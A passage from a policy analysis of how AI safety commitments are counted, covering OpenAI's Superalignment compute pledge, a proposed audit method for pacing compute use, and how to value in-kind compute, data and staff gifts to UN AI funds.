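The economic case for a target is that companies have too little reason to pay for safety on their own. Blomquist and colleagues argue that everyone benefits from safer AI, while the company that does the work bears the cost. Each company can therefore wait for others to act. A common minimum would reduce the advantage of waiting, because competitors would have to pay as well. A minimum set as a percentage would also grow with research budgets, whereas a fixed sum would soon look small.

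Critics can reply that a company could meet the target by relabelling its work. Northgate can raise its share from 12 to 35 per cent by calling its mixed training "safety", without hiring anyone or changing any experiments. Under the narrow definition, reaching a third of the same budget would mean raising spending from $200 million to $3.3 billion, and there may not be enough experienced researchers to spend that money well. A company might therefore have to change almost nothing or reorganise completely to meet the same target, depending on a definition that Bengio and colleagues left open.

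Spending is also only an input to safety work. If salaries for alignment researchers double, Northgate's narrow figure rises sharply even if the amount of research stays the same. If a new tool does the work of a $100 million monitoring team for $20 million, the company appears to care less about safety. A company can even raise its percentage by cutting capabilities research, without funding any new safety research. People who want AI development to slow down might still welcome that.

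Supporters reasonably answer the complaint about inputs by pointing out that nobody can yet measure how much a research project has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and that a company has to set its budget years before the results are clear. Gan's simulations give some support to fixing a share early. In them, committing to a constant share of computing before anyone knew how well safety research works did almost as well as choosing the share later, unless safety work also advanced capabilities. These results depend on assumed numbers for risk and growth, and they concern computing rather than money. But the exception is important here, because whether Northgate meets the target depends on the mixed training category.

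Relabelling is harder to address. An agreed definition would help, as NATO's does for defence spending, but companies would still argue over borderline work. Requiring a breakdown like Northgate's, with computing and staff costs shown separately and mixed work on its own line, would be more useful at first. Readers could then calculate 2 per cent under a narrow definition or 35 per cent under a broader one, and either way see whether spending on alignment research had grown since the previous year.

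Governments could also ask for evidence of what the money bought. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments names outside organisations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR. Unlike a percentage in a press release, such a list gives a regulator someone outside the company to ask, though it does not show how thorough the tests were or what they cost.

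## Counting computing time reserved for safety or withheld from capabilities research

A company that pledges computing time doesn't have to decide which salaries count as safety spending, and it must divide its chips among projects anyway. Even so, the best-known pledge of this kind ended in a dispute over how to count it. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI voluntarily pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

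### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The phrase "secured to date" refers to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had only ordered, but does not specify how much of it the work would get in any one year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports for Fortune that the team never learned which schedule applied. The promise could have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

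Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s in the first year and 100,000 in the fourth (invented figures). The table shows how many chips alignment research would get under two readings of the pledge, and under a promise of 20 per cent of the chips the company has at the time.

| Year | Fleet | 5% of first-year fleet | 20% of first-year fleet | 20% of current fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
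| 2 | 25,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| **Total chip-years** | **185,000** | **2,000** | **8,000** | **37,000** |

By the fourth year, 20 per cent of the old fleet is 2 per cent of the new one. Over the whole period, the fixed 20 per cent comes to 4.3 per cent of the company's computing, and the 5 per cent reading comes to 1.1 per cent. A company that waits can also keep the promise with a smaller share of its fleet. Under the 5 per cent reading, a company that gave 200 chips in each of the first three years could provide the remaining 1,400 chip-years in the fourth with 1.4 per cent of its fleet.

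OpenAI did not promise the amounts in the last column, though many people probably thought it had. The South China Morning Post referred to the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which merges the baseline with the period. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the pledge as 20 per cent of the company's computing resources and gave no baseline date.

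OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 computing power. The team received a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and senior staff routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

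*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker article in which four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Members of the team believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. If the team's chips were A100s and the rest of the fleet were H100s, for example, 1.5 per cent of the chips would supply less than half a per cent of the computing power.

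The 1 to 2 per cent figure does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If the fleet had already grown to two and a half times its July 2023 size, 2 per cent of it would equal 5 per cent of the old fleet, which is enough under the 5 per cent reading. The same article contains more damaging evidence about what OpenAI's managers intended. It reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

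In 2024 five US senators sent OpenAI a letter, available on Senator Brian Schatz's website, asking whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it continued to uphold the pledge, but it gave no current percentage in that answer. It added that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

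The 2023 announcement partly supports that reply, because OpenAI said in it that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement promised the computing for aligning superintelligent systems, and it described OpenAI's work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT as additional to the new team's work. "AI safety" would include all of that, so the reply widened the range of work that counted and made the target easier to reach. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has time left, and outsiders have no published figures to check its progress.

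### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline is reasonable for a one-off project, since the company knows on the first day how much computing power it has given up. It works poorly for a continuing commitment in such a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so a share of what a company had at the baseline date soon becomes a small share of its current total.

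With a moving baseline the share stays the same, but the company cannot know in advance how much computing it will have to provide, and it has to disclose its current total in every period. Outsiders can only estimate that total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes one set of estimates, covering the computing that five large developers use for research and for running models. That differs from the computing they own, because some developers mostly rent. A pledge could combine the two baselines by promising a share of the current fleet, but never less than a stated number of chip-hours.

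The effects reverse when a commitment sets a maximum. If a company may use no more than a fifth of its 2023 fleet for capabilities research, the limit becomes a smaller share of its total fleet as the fleet grows. A limit of a fifth of the current fleet instead rises with every chip the company buys.

Reserving computing for safety does not limit how a company uses the rest. OpenAI could have given a fifth of its fleet to alignment and spent the other four-fifths on making its models more capable. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. In response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for domestic regulation. Under one of them, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing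 to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research.

### How Dean and Larsen would count

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a way to produce such percentages, though the proposal has no legal force. The method starts with a log of everything a company's chips do, measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

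Each log entry is classed as research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, or monitoring. It records the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. The company keeps a transcript too, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data. Entries for research jobs include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. An auditor could use these links to trace a chain of automated research back to its beginning.

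The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. This changes each activity's share of the computing as well as the total. If a company gives 1,000 H100s to safety and 1,000 B300s to capabilities research, each gets half the GPU-hours. Capabilities research gets 69 per cent of the computing when the hours are weighted by 16-bit speed, and 77 per cent when they are weighted by TPP. A company that put its safety team on its oldest chips would therefore have to report a smaller share for safety than if it counted unweighted GPU-hours.

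Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its capacity was idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that it has not started using. The result is a breakdown of all its computing. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with an invented company:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
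| Capabilities research and development | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

The 66 per cent appears to combine 64 per cent for capabilities research itself and 2 per cent for customer use that the company later trains on. "Everything else" in the unpaced case consists of 4 per cent for classifiers that detect misuse, 4 per cent for other research and 7 per cent for idle chips. Including idle chips in the total lowers all the other shares. Without them, the 66 per cent would be 71 per cent.

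A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents supplies 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. Capabilities research uses 22.2 million of them in the unpaced example and 6.7 million in the paced example. The company does not have to switch off any chips, and it can earn money from most of the computing it moves to other uses.

The 20 per cent is a share of the company's fleet at any given time, so growth can undo the cut. Once the fleet reaches 330,000 H100-equivalents, capabilities researchers can use 66,000, as many as they had before the limit. If the fleet triples every year, it reaches that size in about 13 months. The researchers would still have far fewer than the 218,000 they would have had without pacing, but a government that wanted to hold their computing steady would have to keep lowering the percentage. AI Futures Project objects to any constant percentage because most of the time gained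 would come while AI systems are still relatively weak, and the group would rather have it later, when the risks are greater.

### What the company would publish

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks containing the breakdown, the method behind it, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would choose at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

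A sample of that size would catch large misclassifications more reliably than small ones. If a tenth of the computing in the non-capabilities category belonged under capabilities, a draw of 30 would include at least one misplaced project 96 per cent of the time. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 per cent, rising to 91 per cent over four reports with fresh draws. Someone would also have to recognise the misclassification from the project's description.

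Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the SB 53 risk framework, which California can enforce. Later, the figures could go into financial disclosures, or regulators could require them directly. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves, to be sure they were not lying.

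### Borderline work and the companies in scope

Dean and Larsen count work entirely as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports those activities. Under this rule, at most 4 per cent of the $7 billion research computing budget at Northgate, the invented laboratory, would count as non-capabilities work. Under the broad definition of safety spending, which includes the mixed training, 31 per cent of the same budget would count as safety.

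This strict rule makes sense for a limit, because a company that could move mixed work out of the capabilities category could easily meet the target. But the rule is hard to apply literally. A study of why a model gives dishonest answers might help engineers build a more useful model a year later, and so might a good safety test. Dean and Larsen also define non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, which is a looser standard than having none. They admit that their definition is not crisp and has many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary is not very important as long as a company cannot use its non-capabilities computing to make large gains in capability.

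AI Futures Project would avoid most of the need to classify work as safety or capabilities research by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code of the work they count toward the safety minimum. A company could still count capabilities research, but it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, which it could tolerate losing entirely to capabilities research, and raise it as the rules improved. Researchers might avoid using a company's best models and methods in experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant, so the group would allow some exceptions. It assumes that a 25 per cent safety minimum would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing spent on them directly. That would double the effective share for capabilities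 research from 5 to 10 per cent.

Dean and Larsen count all the computing a company uses, presumably including rented chips. They write about AI companies in general and consider in an appendix how to limit pacing to frontier companies. Starting with SB 53 would narrow the scope in practice, because only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. This requirement applies to Northgate but not to Larkfield, which could use all 31,200 of its H100s for capabilities research without reporting the share to anyone.

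### How large the error could be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A binding limit would strongly pressure companies to report a low figure for capabilities research. Two of their biggest worries are relevant computing outside the company's own records and capabilities work that the company has miscategorized. Either can happen without deliberate deception, so they want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also acknowledge that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

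They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. How useful this is depends on whether the 6 per cent is a share of all computing or of the capabilities figure. If it is a share of all computing, a company that reports 20 per cent for capabilities research could be using 26 per cent. That is 30 per cent more than it reported, the same margin that the European Commission accepts for estimates of training compute. If it is a share of the capabilities figure, the true share would be at most 21.2 per cent, which is precise enough for most purposes.

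The people who designed the method also made the estimate, and no public trial appears to have tested it. Some of the tools that would help are also unfinished. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the field is still developing and piloting ways to prove, for example, that a group of chips is only running models and not training them. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access inside each company, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within the United States, but it wants stronger checks on the hardware for an agreement between countries.

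### Responses and alternatives

No laboratory or audit firm appears to have responded publicly to Dean and Larsen by late November 2026, little more than a week after they published. At about that time, according to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI was promoting a different measure. It published figures on how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved and proposed using them to pace development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. It tracks a result of research, so a company could not meet a perplexity limit by relabelling projects. But a measure taken at the end of pre-training would miss any gains from later reinforcement learning.

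Others have doubts about pacing itself. The Institute for Progress also favours moving resources toward inference and new applications, but only if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who set out the institute's advice in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from before the proposal, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Counting computing time partly avoids this problem, because an auditor can check a share of GPU-hours without ranking any models. But if Lambert is right, it will be hard to tell whether the limit has slowed anything.

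The drop from 66 to 20 per cent may slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the one before. American companies that gave up a large share of their computing would therefore lose less ground to Chinese ones than people expect. This is reassuring for anyone worried about competition, but it also means that a large cut in computing delays progress by less than they might expect.

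Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research computing for safety is the closest thing to a real disclosure so far. It excludes computing used to serve customers. In the unpaced example, 4 of the 68 percentage points for research go to non-capabilities work, which is also about 6 per cent, though the two figures may use different definitions. No company is known to have published the full breakdown every two weeks, or to have had an outside auditor check one. Nor is it known whether two auditors with the same log would classify the same projects as capabilities research. AI Futures Project recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent now, partly because the details of what companies must publish are not yet settled.

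## Putting a value on computing time, data and staff given in kind

Dean and Larsen's breakdown needs no prices because it measures a share of a company's total chip-hours. But companies usually announce gifts of computing time in dollars, so someone has to choose a price, as with Larkfield's loan of chips to a university.

The main international proposal for gifts of computing time, data and staff comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in his July 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). UN members had requested the report in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology. They asked only for voluntary options (the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces the request), so the proposal binds no government or company.

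### What the UN report counts as support

Guterres proposes a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion from governments, philanthropies and possibly companies. Over two to four years, it would help countries that have almost no computing power, data or AI specialists start running pilot projects. The proposal also includes a platform where funders would coordinate their plans, and a mechanism to match in-kind gifts with countries that ask for them.

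The gifts could include computing credits (prepaid amounts to spend on a cloud company's services), training programmes, access to computers for experiments, and datasets in languages that AI systems handle badly. Guterres adds examples of existing non-financial support. A German agency trains officials in AI policy, UK Biobank gives 30,000 researchers access to health data, a group in Nepal set up telehealth centres with donated equipment, and a coalition of 50 partners offers AI courses.

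None of the four examples has a dollar value. The closest thing to a measure of results is the claim that over 87 per cent of the German programme's graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A national strategy has many authors, so it would be hard to work out the training's value from this figure.

The report contains no rule for valuing anything given in kind. It also uses a broad idea of a gift, which includes partnerships where companies provide services "at cost or below market rates" in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. It does not define cost or market rates. It defines "financing" as financial resources such as grants and loans, which suggests that gifts in kind would not count toward the $1 billion to $3 billion, but it does not rule them out.

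### The Fund at the end of 2026

Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the Fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026), but he appears not to have published them by late November. On 23 November he told an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that he had proposed a fund (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will inherit a proposal for which no money has been announced.

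Work on in-kind contributions has moved faster. Guterres had invited countries to set up AI centres and join them in a network to make in-kind contributions easier to arrange. The network began work in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). By November it had 27 centres. Fudan hosts the Chinese member, which helped to plan the network's charter and a list of its resources. A valuation rule would fit well in that list.

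Cash is harder to find. The UN already has a separate, much smaller Digital Cooperation Fund, which pays for work on AI governance and digital public services. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), puts total commitments at $8.6 million by March 2026, more than two years after the first donors signed up. The proposed Global Fund's $3 billion target is about 350 times that amount and close to the UN's whole approved budget for 2026, which Franczak and Abrar (2026) put at $3.45 billion in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*. They add that members owed the UN about $1.57 billion in unpaid dues at the end of 2025. The UN therefore has good reason to welcome gifts in kind and little reason to question the value that donors put on them.

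### One gift of computing credits

Suppose Halden, an invented cloud company, gives a low-income country's national AI centre $10 million in computing credits. At Halden's list price of $4 an hour for an H100, the credits buy 2.5 million hours, as much as 285 H100s can supply in a year. Large customers pay only $2 an hour. Halden's running cost for electricity, staff and buildings is 80 cents an hour, and its full cost, including a share of what it paid for the chips, is $1.50. When the credits expire after two years, the centre has used 1 million hours, or 40 per cent.

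| Price per hour | Whole gift | Hours actually used |
|---|---|---|
| List price ($4.00) | $10 million | $4 million |
| Large customers' price ($2.00) | $5 million | $2 million |
| Halden's full cost ($1.50) | $3.75 million | $1.5 million |
| Halden's running cost ($0.80) | $2 million | $0.8 million |

The highest value is more than twelve times the lowest. At list price, this one gift is worth more than the total twelve donors had committed to the Digital Cooperation Fund, but at the price large customers pay, it is worth a little over half as much.

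**List price.** Anyone can look up a list price, and a small centre buying alone might have to pay it. But Halden sets the price, and if it charged $5 it could report $12.5 million for the same 2.5 million hours. Few recipients would have bought that much even at $4. If the centre had planned to spend $600,000 on computing, the gift saved it $600,000 and gave it extra hours it had not thought worth the price.

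**The price large customers pay** is closer to what it would cost to replace the gift. A UN fund buying for thirty countries could probably negotiate a discount, and could then buy for $5 million in cash what Halden values at $10 million. But large customers' contracts are usually confidential, so an auditor would have to see some of them, or the fund could invite bids from several companies and use the winning price.

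**The provider's cost.** Cost measures what Halden gave up, which depends on what the chips would otherwise have been doing. If they would have stood idle, Halden gave up little more than the electricity, which comes to $250,000 at one kilowatt per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Halden turned away paying customers to make room, it gave up $5 million in sales. A cost rule also rewards waste, because a less efficient rival with a full cost of $2.25 an hour would get $5.6 million in credit for the same gift.

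Counting only the computing hours used would discourage companies from announcing credits that nobody can use, and might lead Halden to send engineers along with its credits. But it could also steer gifts toward richer countries, which can use them at once. The countries that Guterres wants to help first have unreliable electricity and internet connections and few AI specialists, so they may leave a large part of any gift unused. A high share of use also doesn't prove that a gift did much good, because the centre could use up its credits on pointless jobs.

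The choice of price would affect the Fund's total if it accepted credits toward its target. Suppose donors reached $3 billion, half in cash and half in credits valued at list price. Using Halden's prices, the total would be $2.25 billion if the credits were valued at the rate large customers pay, and $1.8 billion if they were valued at running cost. In each case, the Fund would have only $1.5 billion in cash for salaries, power lines and anything else that a cloud company does not sell.

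### Discounted sales and second-hand chips

The words "at cost or below market rates" raise a further problem, because the recipient of a discounted service pays for it. Suppose Halden sells the centre the same 2.5 million hours at its full cost of $1.50 an hour, or $3.75 million in total. Halden's contribution is $6.25 million if measured against the list price, $1.25 million if measured against what large customers pay, and zero if measured against its own cost.

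If Halden charged $3 an hour instead, it could still claim a contribution of $2.5 million for selling below the market rate. But the centre would be paying 50 per cent more than a large customer, and Halden would earn $3.75 million above its full cost. It would be hard to call this in-kind support. A rule that subtracted the recipient's payment from the price large customers pay would give a contribution of less than zero, so the sale would not count.

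Counting rules need to cover how age affects the value of donated hardware. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Suppose a company contributes 1,000 used A100s that it bought for $12,000 each and could now resell for $4,000 each. The gift is worth $12 million at the purchase price, $4 million at the resale price, and nothing in the company's own accounts if it has already written the chips off. Donor governments similarly argued over how to price the surplus Covid-19 vaccines they reported as aid.

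The pool would also have to power the chips. If each uses 0.6 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running all 1,000 for a year costs about $0.8 million. Whoever pays that bill is also contributing, though the donor's announcement would rarely include it.

### Staff, data and software

Suppose the government of a poorer country lends ten engineers to a regional AI centre for a year, each on a salary of $30,000, and an American company lends ten equally skilled engineers on $300,000 each. If contributions are valued by salary, the government is credited with $300,000 and the company with $3 million for the same work. If they are valued at a standard rate of $100,000 per person-year, each is credited with $1 million. The standard rate treats the two donors equally, but it would ignore any differences in skill, and the company would complain that it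 spent three times what it was credited for.

Data is harder to value because the owner can give it away and still have it. Suppose a health ministry spent $400,000 recording patients' questions in a language that few AI systems handle well, and a developer would pay $2 million for exclusive use of the recordings. Sending another copy costs almost nothing. If five research groups get a copy, the ministry might claim $400,000 once or $2 million five times. The second claim is too high, because the developer would pay less if four others had the same recordings.

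The ministry's data may also be part of what a company gets in return for its gift. If Halden gives credits worth $5 million at the large-customer price and receives recordings that would have cost it $2 million, its net gift is $3 million. The UN report describes these partnerships as exchanges in which companies gain access to markets and talent, but it does not propose a way to subtract the value of what they receive.

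Software has the same property as data. Franczak and Abrar describe Primero, a case-management system for child protection that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, supports and that over 40 countries have used. Suppose a similar program cost $5 million to build and $50,000 to adapt for each country, while a commercial licence would cost each country $500,000. For 40 countries, the program would be worth $20 million if valued by the licence fees avoided, or $7 million if valued by what the donors spent. Franczak and Abrar estimate that digital gifts on the UNICEF model could reach the equivalent of hundreds of millions of dollars a year "at low marginal cost". They also warn that such gifts must be valued transparently and could leave the UN dependent on large technology companies. Both warnings also apply to computing credits.

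### How the UN and the EU record such gifts

The UN keeps its accounts under the International Public Sector Accounting Standards, which treat donated goods and donated services differently. According to the notes to its audited financial statements, the UN records donated goods worth more than $20,000 as revenue at fair value, meaning a market price or an independent appraisal. The standards let each organisation decide whether to record donated services. The UN Secretariat has chosen not to, and describes services worth more than $20,000 only in the notes.

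Suppose Halden made its gift to the UN itself. If it gave 285 H100s worth $30,000 each, the UN would record $8.6 million in revenue. If it instead gave a year's access to the same chips in its own data centre, the UN would most likely treat the gift as a service and record no revenue from it. The distinction makes sense in accounts, which are meant to show what the UN owns and can spend. It would be a poor basis for crediting donors, because a company that pays for electricity and maintenance as well as chips may have given more than one that donates only the chips.

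The EU has a method for crediting its partners in joint undertakings, bodies it runs with companies and sometimes governments to fund some of its research. One of them, EuroHPC, buys and operates supercomputers, including machines for AI. The binding 2021 EU regulation that governs EuroHPC requires its private members to contribute at least €900 million. They do this mainly in kind, by covering part of the cost of joint research projects.

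A partner's in-kind contribution is what the project cost it, under its normal accounting practices, minus the public money it received for the project. If a company spends €10 million on a project and gets €6 million in grants, its in-kind contribution is €4 million. The method does not use list prices, and it would value Halden's gift at roughly its full cost of $3.75 million, less any subsidy.

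A partner's counted contribution therefore shrinks when grants are more generous. If public money paid for the whole project, the company's contribution would count as zero, however valuable its work was. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, has warned in its yearly reports on the joint undertakings that EuroHPC's private members are far behind their target. An advantage of the cost method is that auditors can see this shortfall, which list prices might have hidden.

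Some other joint undertakings let partners count "additional activities", related projects that companies pay for outside the joint programme. An independent auditor hired by the company certifies the cost. The 2014 regulations barred EU bodies from auditing these costs, so the public had to rely on the certificate. It is also doubtful whether this spending is additional, since a company may be reporting research it had already planned.

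The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. It offered researchers both cash grants of up to £1 million and donated cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, which it valued at up to £5 million. If large customers paid half the list price, as Halden's do, credits worth £5 million at list price would replace only £2.5 million of spending. A donor that gave £3 million in cash would then have contributed more, despite the smaller figure. Combining cash and credits makes sense for researchers, who need computing but can't pay salaries with credits.

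### Who gains from each valuation

Cloud companies gain most when their gifts are valued at list prices, especially if they have spare chips. Halden could announce a $10 million gift that cost it $250,000 in electricity. The announcement might also bring influence, because Guterres suggests that donors sit on the steering committee that guides the Fund's decisions. If seats went to the largest donors and gifts in kind counted, Halden would rank above a government that gave $6 million in cash if the Fund used list prices, but below it if the Fund used the price large customers pay.

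Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* warns that any fund or system for in-kind contributions has to prevent conflicts of interest. One way to do this is to follow the Digital Cooperation Fund, which lets outside partners work on its projects with their own resources but gives them no part in decisions about the projects or the fund. If Guterres's Fund had such a rule, a company whose contribution was overvalued would still get good publicity, but it would not get a vote in the Fund's decisions.

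Generous valuations of in-kind contributions disadvantage governments that give cash, because their gifts look small by comparison. States with skilled staff but low wages do better under a standard rate for each month of work than under any rule based on cost. States that supply data do best when the count uses the price a buyer would pay. States that contribute staff or data are often recipients too, and leaving out these contributions would make them look more dependent than they are.

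If gifts in kind are overvalued, a government may see a $3 billion target already met on paper and decide that its own money is no longer needed. The centre would then have computing credits without the staff or electricity to use them. Overvaluation would be less worrying if gifts in kind only ever came on top of cash, because two and a half million chip-hours are useful whatever value the company claims for them, and a flattering number may persuade a company to give when it otherwise would not.

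For the recipient, the largest cost may come after the gift ends. The centre used 500,000 hours a year, so if it stays with Halden at list price it will pay $2 million a year. Halden would make $3.20 an hour after running costs, and in about six months would recover the $800,000 it spent running the free hours. The centre could switch to a cheaper supplier, but it might first have to rewrite its software, retrain its staff and pay to move its data. If switching cost $500,000, the free computing, valued at $2 million at the large-customer price, would be worth only $1.5 million to the centre. Credits that the centre could spend with any of several companies would avoid most of this problem, but Halden would have less reason to offer them.

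## Adding up pledges, signatories and results

A fund that has priced donated computing time must still decide whether to add the gift to its total when the donor announces it, when the donor signs a contract, or when the recipient can use it. The same choice arises for cash. Totals in headlines usually include gifts as soon as donors announce them.

### The $60 billion and the €200 billion

In February 2025, the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. In April, leaders at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent. Guterres's report for the United Nations cites both, then warns that several recent announcements, which it doesn't name, came "without a clear identification of funding sources".

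The African fund may not exist yet. According to the UN, the summit "resolved to establish" it, but *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford white paper published ten months after the summit, reports that leaders "proposed" it. Neither wording means that anyone has paid into the fund.

Most of InvestAI's €200 billion total is private money. When Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the programme, she said that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through a separate group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, and that InvestAI would add €50 billion. Adding the group's €150 billion to InvestAI's €200 billion would therefore count the private money twice. The Commission also planned to draw its first contributions from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, so some of the public money was not new.

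Donor countries have argued over the same distinctions in climate finance. The table uses invented figures to show how much these distinctions can matter for a regional AI fund that announces $1 billion. A sum is committed once a contributor has signed an agreement to provide it, and paid once it has reached the fund's projects.

| Source of money | Announced ($ million) | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
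| New government money | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Money moved from existing government programmes | 200 | 150 | 60 |
| Private investment the fund expects to attract | 700 | 50 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **280** | **90** |

The fund could truthfully report $1 billion, $280 million or $90 million, as long as it labelled the figure. New government money that has reached a project comes to $20 million, or 2 per cent of the $1 billion headline figure. The $700 million is a forecast that assumes each public dollar will attract $2.33 from private investors. If each attracts only 50 cents, the fund will have $450 million.

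Moving money from an older programme can be a good decision, but it leaves that programme with $200 million less, so a count of new resources should exclude the money. Some pledge campaigns deliberately count existing commitments. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, runs one called Partner2Connect to bring internet access to poorly connected regions, and it accepts existing projects alongside new ones. It had gathered over $82 billion in pledges, according to ICTbusiness' *Over $82 Billion Pledged to ITU's Partner2Connect Coalition*. Companies get credit for work they are already doing, but the total doesn't show how much investment the campaign has caused. ITU has since passed its pledge target and plans to focus more on carrying out the pledges and monitoring progress.

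Money can also be counted more than once when it passes through several organisations. If a development bank lends a government $50 million, the government gives it to an AI fund and the fund grants it to a university, the bank, the government and the fund can each report $50 million of support for AI. The government also has to repay the loan. The UN report uses "funding" only for money that nobody has to repay, but headlines rarely distinguish such money from loans.

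One of the UN's own suggestions would create a similar risk. Guterres proposes AI development bonds, modelled on bonds that pay for vaccines. Donor governments would make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges, providing money at once, and the donors' later payments would repay the investors. If donors pledged $1 billion and the bonds raised $800 million, the projects would get about $800 million, but adding the pledges to the bond sales would give a total of $1.8 billion.

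Counting a company's ordinary business spending can inflate a total even more. Velasco and colleagues define AI funding commitments as development money, not commercial capital spending. But their list of recent commitments includes $18 billion that Microsoft is investing in South Africa, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil, much of it in data centres that will serve paying customers. The $14.7 billion listed for Brazil also seems to be a currency error, since Microsoft announced 14.7 billion reais, or about $2.7 billion. Correcting it reduces Microsoft's total to $6 billion. Without Microsoft and the proposed African fund, the list comes to $444.5 million: $400 million for Current AI, which supports public datasets and tools, $37 million from Google for projects in Africa, and $7.5 million for a centre in Rwanda.

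A correct total may not show who gets the money. According to the UN report, even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might not cover 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. InvestAI would not help those states either, because its investment is meant for Europe.

### Ninety endorsements in Antalya

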